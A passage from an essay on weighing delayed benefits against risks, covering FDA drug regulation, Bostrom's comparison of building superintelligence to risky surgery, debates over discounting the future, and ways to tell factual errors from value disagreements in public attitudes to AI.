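Approving the drug now is much better on average, and would remain the better choice unless the chance of the side effect exceeded about 17%. But an official who approves it has a one in 20 chance of having to explain 10,000 deaths to Congress, whereas if she waits, probably nobody will ask her about the 2,000.

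The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that Congress had made this mistake when it passed a stricter drug law in 1962. The law passed partly because thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Companies already had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the new law also required them to prove that it worked. Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He concluded that patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones.

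Thalidomide is the obvious case for waiting. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for more data, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. Her delay probably spared thousands of American children from birth defects. It also did patients little harm, because they could take other sedatives. If the table described thalidomide, its figure of 2,000 deaths from waiting would be close to zero, so waiting would have been right even if the risk had looked small.

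However, thalidomide supports the 1962 law less than it seems to. Kelsey kept the drug out using powers the FDA already had, and the law's new requirement was about whether drugs worked. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, Peltzman also considered the benefit of preventing a typical disaster of this kind through two more years of testing.

His figures have other problems. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless ones that the law was meant to stop. Research may also have been getting harder. Economists later found that research had become less productive at British companies too, though the fall was steeper in the United States. Reason expected the FDA's defenders to challenge a more basic assumption, that buyers can judge whether a medicine works. They have a point, since a patient who feels better after taking a pill might have recovered without it.

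Cato Institute's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes how coolly policymakers received attempts to measure whether the FDA was too strict. It also concedes that approving a drug depends on values people may not share. Two people who accept every number in the table could still disagree if one thinks, as many doctors do, that killing a patient with a bad drug is worse than failing to save one with a good drug. But that person would have to think it nearly four times as bad before preferring to wait.

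People waiting for a benefit are sometimes visible. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up some approvals. The activists knew they were ill and what they were waiting for, and they could get on television. Someone who will develop Alzheimer's in fifteen years doesn't know it yet, so they can't campaign as a patient waiting for treatment.

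### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he likens building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which he prefers to the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 60 million people die every year, and he asks how much danger would be worth accepting if superintelligence could save most of them.

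Bostrom's analysis is "person-affecting", meaning that it counts only what happens to people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, but would live for 1,400 if superintelligence went well and conquered ageing. Even with a 97% chance that it killed everybody, their average life expectancy would be 42 years. Bostrom's simplest model also puts the break-even risk at about 97%. He claims only that taking such a risk would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that the risk would be acceptable.

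His more complicated models allow for safety research, discounting and the possibility that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. They often still favour accepting a high risk of catastrophe. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom's models are meant to extend, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

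The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, which Slovic would put near the top of the list. A patient can weigh the odds and refuse an operation, but a company that builds a superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people, including those who would rather have their 40 years. A dangerous drug can also be withdrawn after it has killed some of its users, whereas no one could correct the mistake after a superintelligence had killed everyone.

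Counting only existing people also leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. Bostrom acknowledges this in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and says he set aside the question of how best to reduce the risk to humanity's whole future. A commenter on the LessWrong version worried that people would quote the surgery metaphor and forget the caveats. Bostrom's calculations do show that delay has victims, but whether it has more victims than haste depends on whose lives count, and modelling can't determine that.

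### Does a benefit matter less because it comes later?

People have good reason to discount a promised cure if their doubts about it are reasonable, although Sozou showed that doubt can look just like impatience. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people who discount for doubt should say that the benefit is less likely, rather than that it matters less. Doubt also doesn't always grow with time. Physicists can predict how radioactive a barrel of waste will be in 1,000 years more confidently than anyone can predict next year's election.

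The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey had no patience with pure time preference, the discounting that would remain even if the cure were certain. In 1928 he called it "ethically indefensible" and put it down to a weak imagination. Economists still use a formula named after him to decide how much a government should discount future consumption:

r = δ + ηg

In the formula r = δ + ηg, r is the discount rate, δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If g is 2% and η is 1, a government with no pure time preference would still discount by 2% a year, because an extra dollar will mean less to future generations, who will be richer. Setting δ at 3% raises the rate to 5%. The ηg term makes sense for money but is much harder to apply to health, since dementia is almost as bad for a richer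 patient.

In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit (1981) wrote about energy policy, whose consequences can last for centuries. At a modest discount rate of 5% a year, one death today counts for more than a billion deaths 430 years from now. Few people would defend that implication. Parfit thought that every good reason for discounting, such as uncertainty or growing wealth, was based on something other than time.

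Discounting affects people alive today as well as those not yet born. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that it favours older people over younger ones alive at the same time. With pure time preference of 3% a year and 25 years between generations, a mother's lifetime well-being counts for about twice as much as her daughter's. Most of the people an Alzheimer's cure would help in fifteen years are already alive, many of them in their fifties and sixties.

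Most moral philosophers agree with Ramsey and Parfit. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen thinks they may have overlooked reasons that depend on a person's relationship to those affected. A father may spend more on his own daughter than on a stranger's without believing that she matters more from everyone's point of view. In a talk with the same title, Mogensen argues that people might likewise care more about those nearer to them in time without denying anyone equal moral status. Perhaps we may favour our children's generation if we have stronger ties to it than to people born 300 years from now.

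Parfit had anticipated this kind of defence and made two objections. First, special ties don't excuse grave harms. The father may buy his daughter a bicycle instead of feeding a stranger's child, but he may not poison that child to get her one. Second, weaker ties can't reduce a person's importance to almost nothing, as a constant discount rate eventually does, because we still owe something to strangers.

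If Parfit's first objection is right, Mogensen's argument does more to excuse neglecting future benefits than to excuse causing future harms. A generation might be allowed to spend less on a cure that mainly helps its distant descendants, but not to run a serious risk of killing them for its own convenience.

People who want the public to take AI's long-term benefits more seriously sometimes complain that voters are short-sighted. But less short-sighted voters would also give more weight to long-term dangers. Suppose AI will bring 20 units of benefit in 15 years and carries a risk of catastrophe in 50 years that counts as 50 units of harm, adjusted for probability. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, the benefit is worth 12.8 units today and the catastrophe 11.4, so AI looks slightly worthwhile. Without time preference, they count for 20 and 50, so the risk outweighs the benefit.

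### Telling errors from values

Suppose Priya reads about Angela Lipps and decides the police should never use facial recognition. She may have overestimated the danger, or she may understand it and object anyway. A researcher could learn a good deal about which is true by changing what she reads and asking her again.

Priya could look at the same number in different words, as Bonner and Newell's participants did with daily and yearly death tolls. If she would ban software that causes "12 wrongful arrests in four years" but tolerate software that causes "three a year", at least one of her answers is a mistake, because the facts are identical. This test doesn't show which answer is wrong, and it isn't fair if the new wording adds information.

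She could learn that the best available count is a little over a dozen known cases. If she had imagined thousands and now changes her mind, her objection rested on a false belief. If she doesn't change her mind, she may think the police shouldn't jail even one person on the basis of a machine's output, or she may suspect that most cases never come to light. Asking what number would satisfy her helps to tell these two reasons apart. If she answers "none", her objection isn't about frequency, and statistics won't change her mind. Researchers could test Biden's claim about nuclear power in the same way, by showing people the deaths from coal and from reactors and seeing whether they still prefer coal.

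Another question is whether Priya treats equal harms alike. Witnesses also pick out the wrong person, and innocent people go to jail as a result. If she is outraged by a program's false match but not by a witness's false identification, she needs to explain the difference. She might answer that one faulty program can repeat its error in every police force that buys it. That is a real difference, and she can show she means it by objecting to other faulty software sold just as widely. Similarly, someone who fears driverless cars because pedestrians never agreed to the risk should be equally troubled by human drivers, since pedestrians didn't agree to that risk either.

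This last test is the hardest to apply, because people can nearly always find some difference between two harms. Sunstein thought it significant that people judged pesticides much riskier than X-rays, but a patient agrees to an X-ray and expects it to help her. Such a difference is more convincing when people name the features that matter to them before they see the cases.

AI enthusiasts can be inconsistent too. If they dismiss warnings of catastrophe because no AI has ever caused one, they can't count a cure for Alzheimer's at full value, since no AI has ever produced one either.
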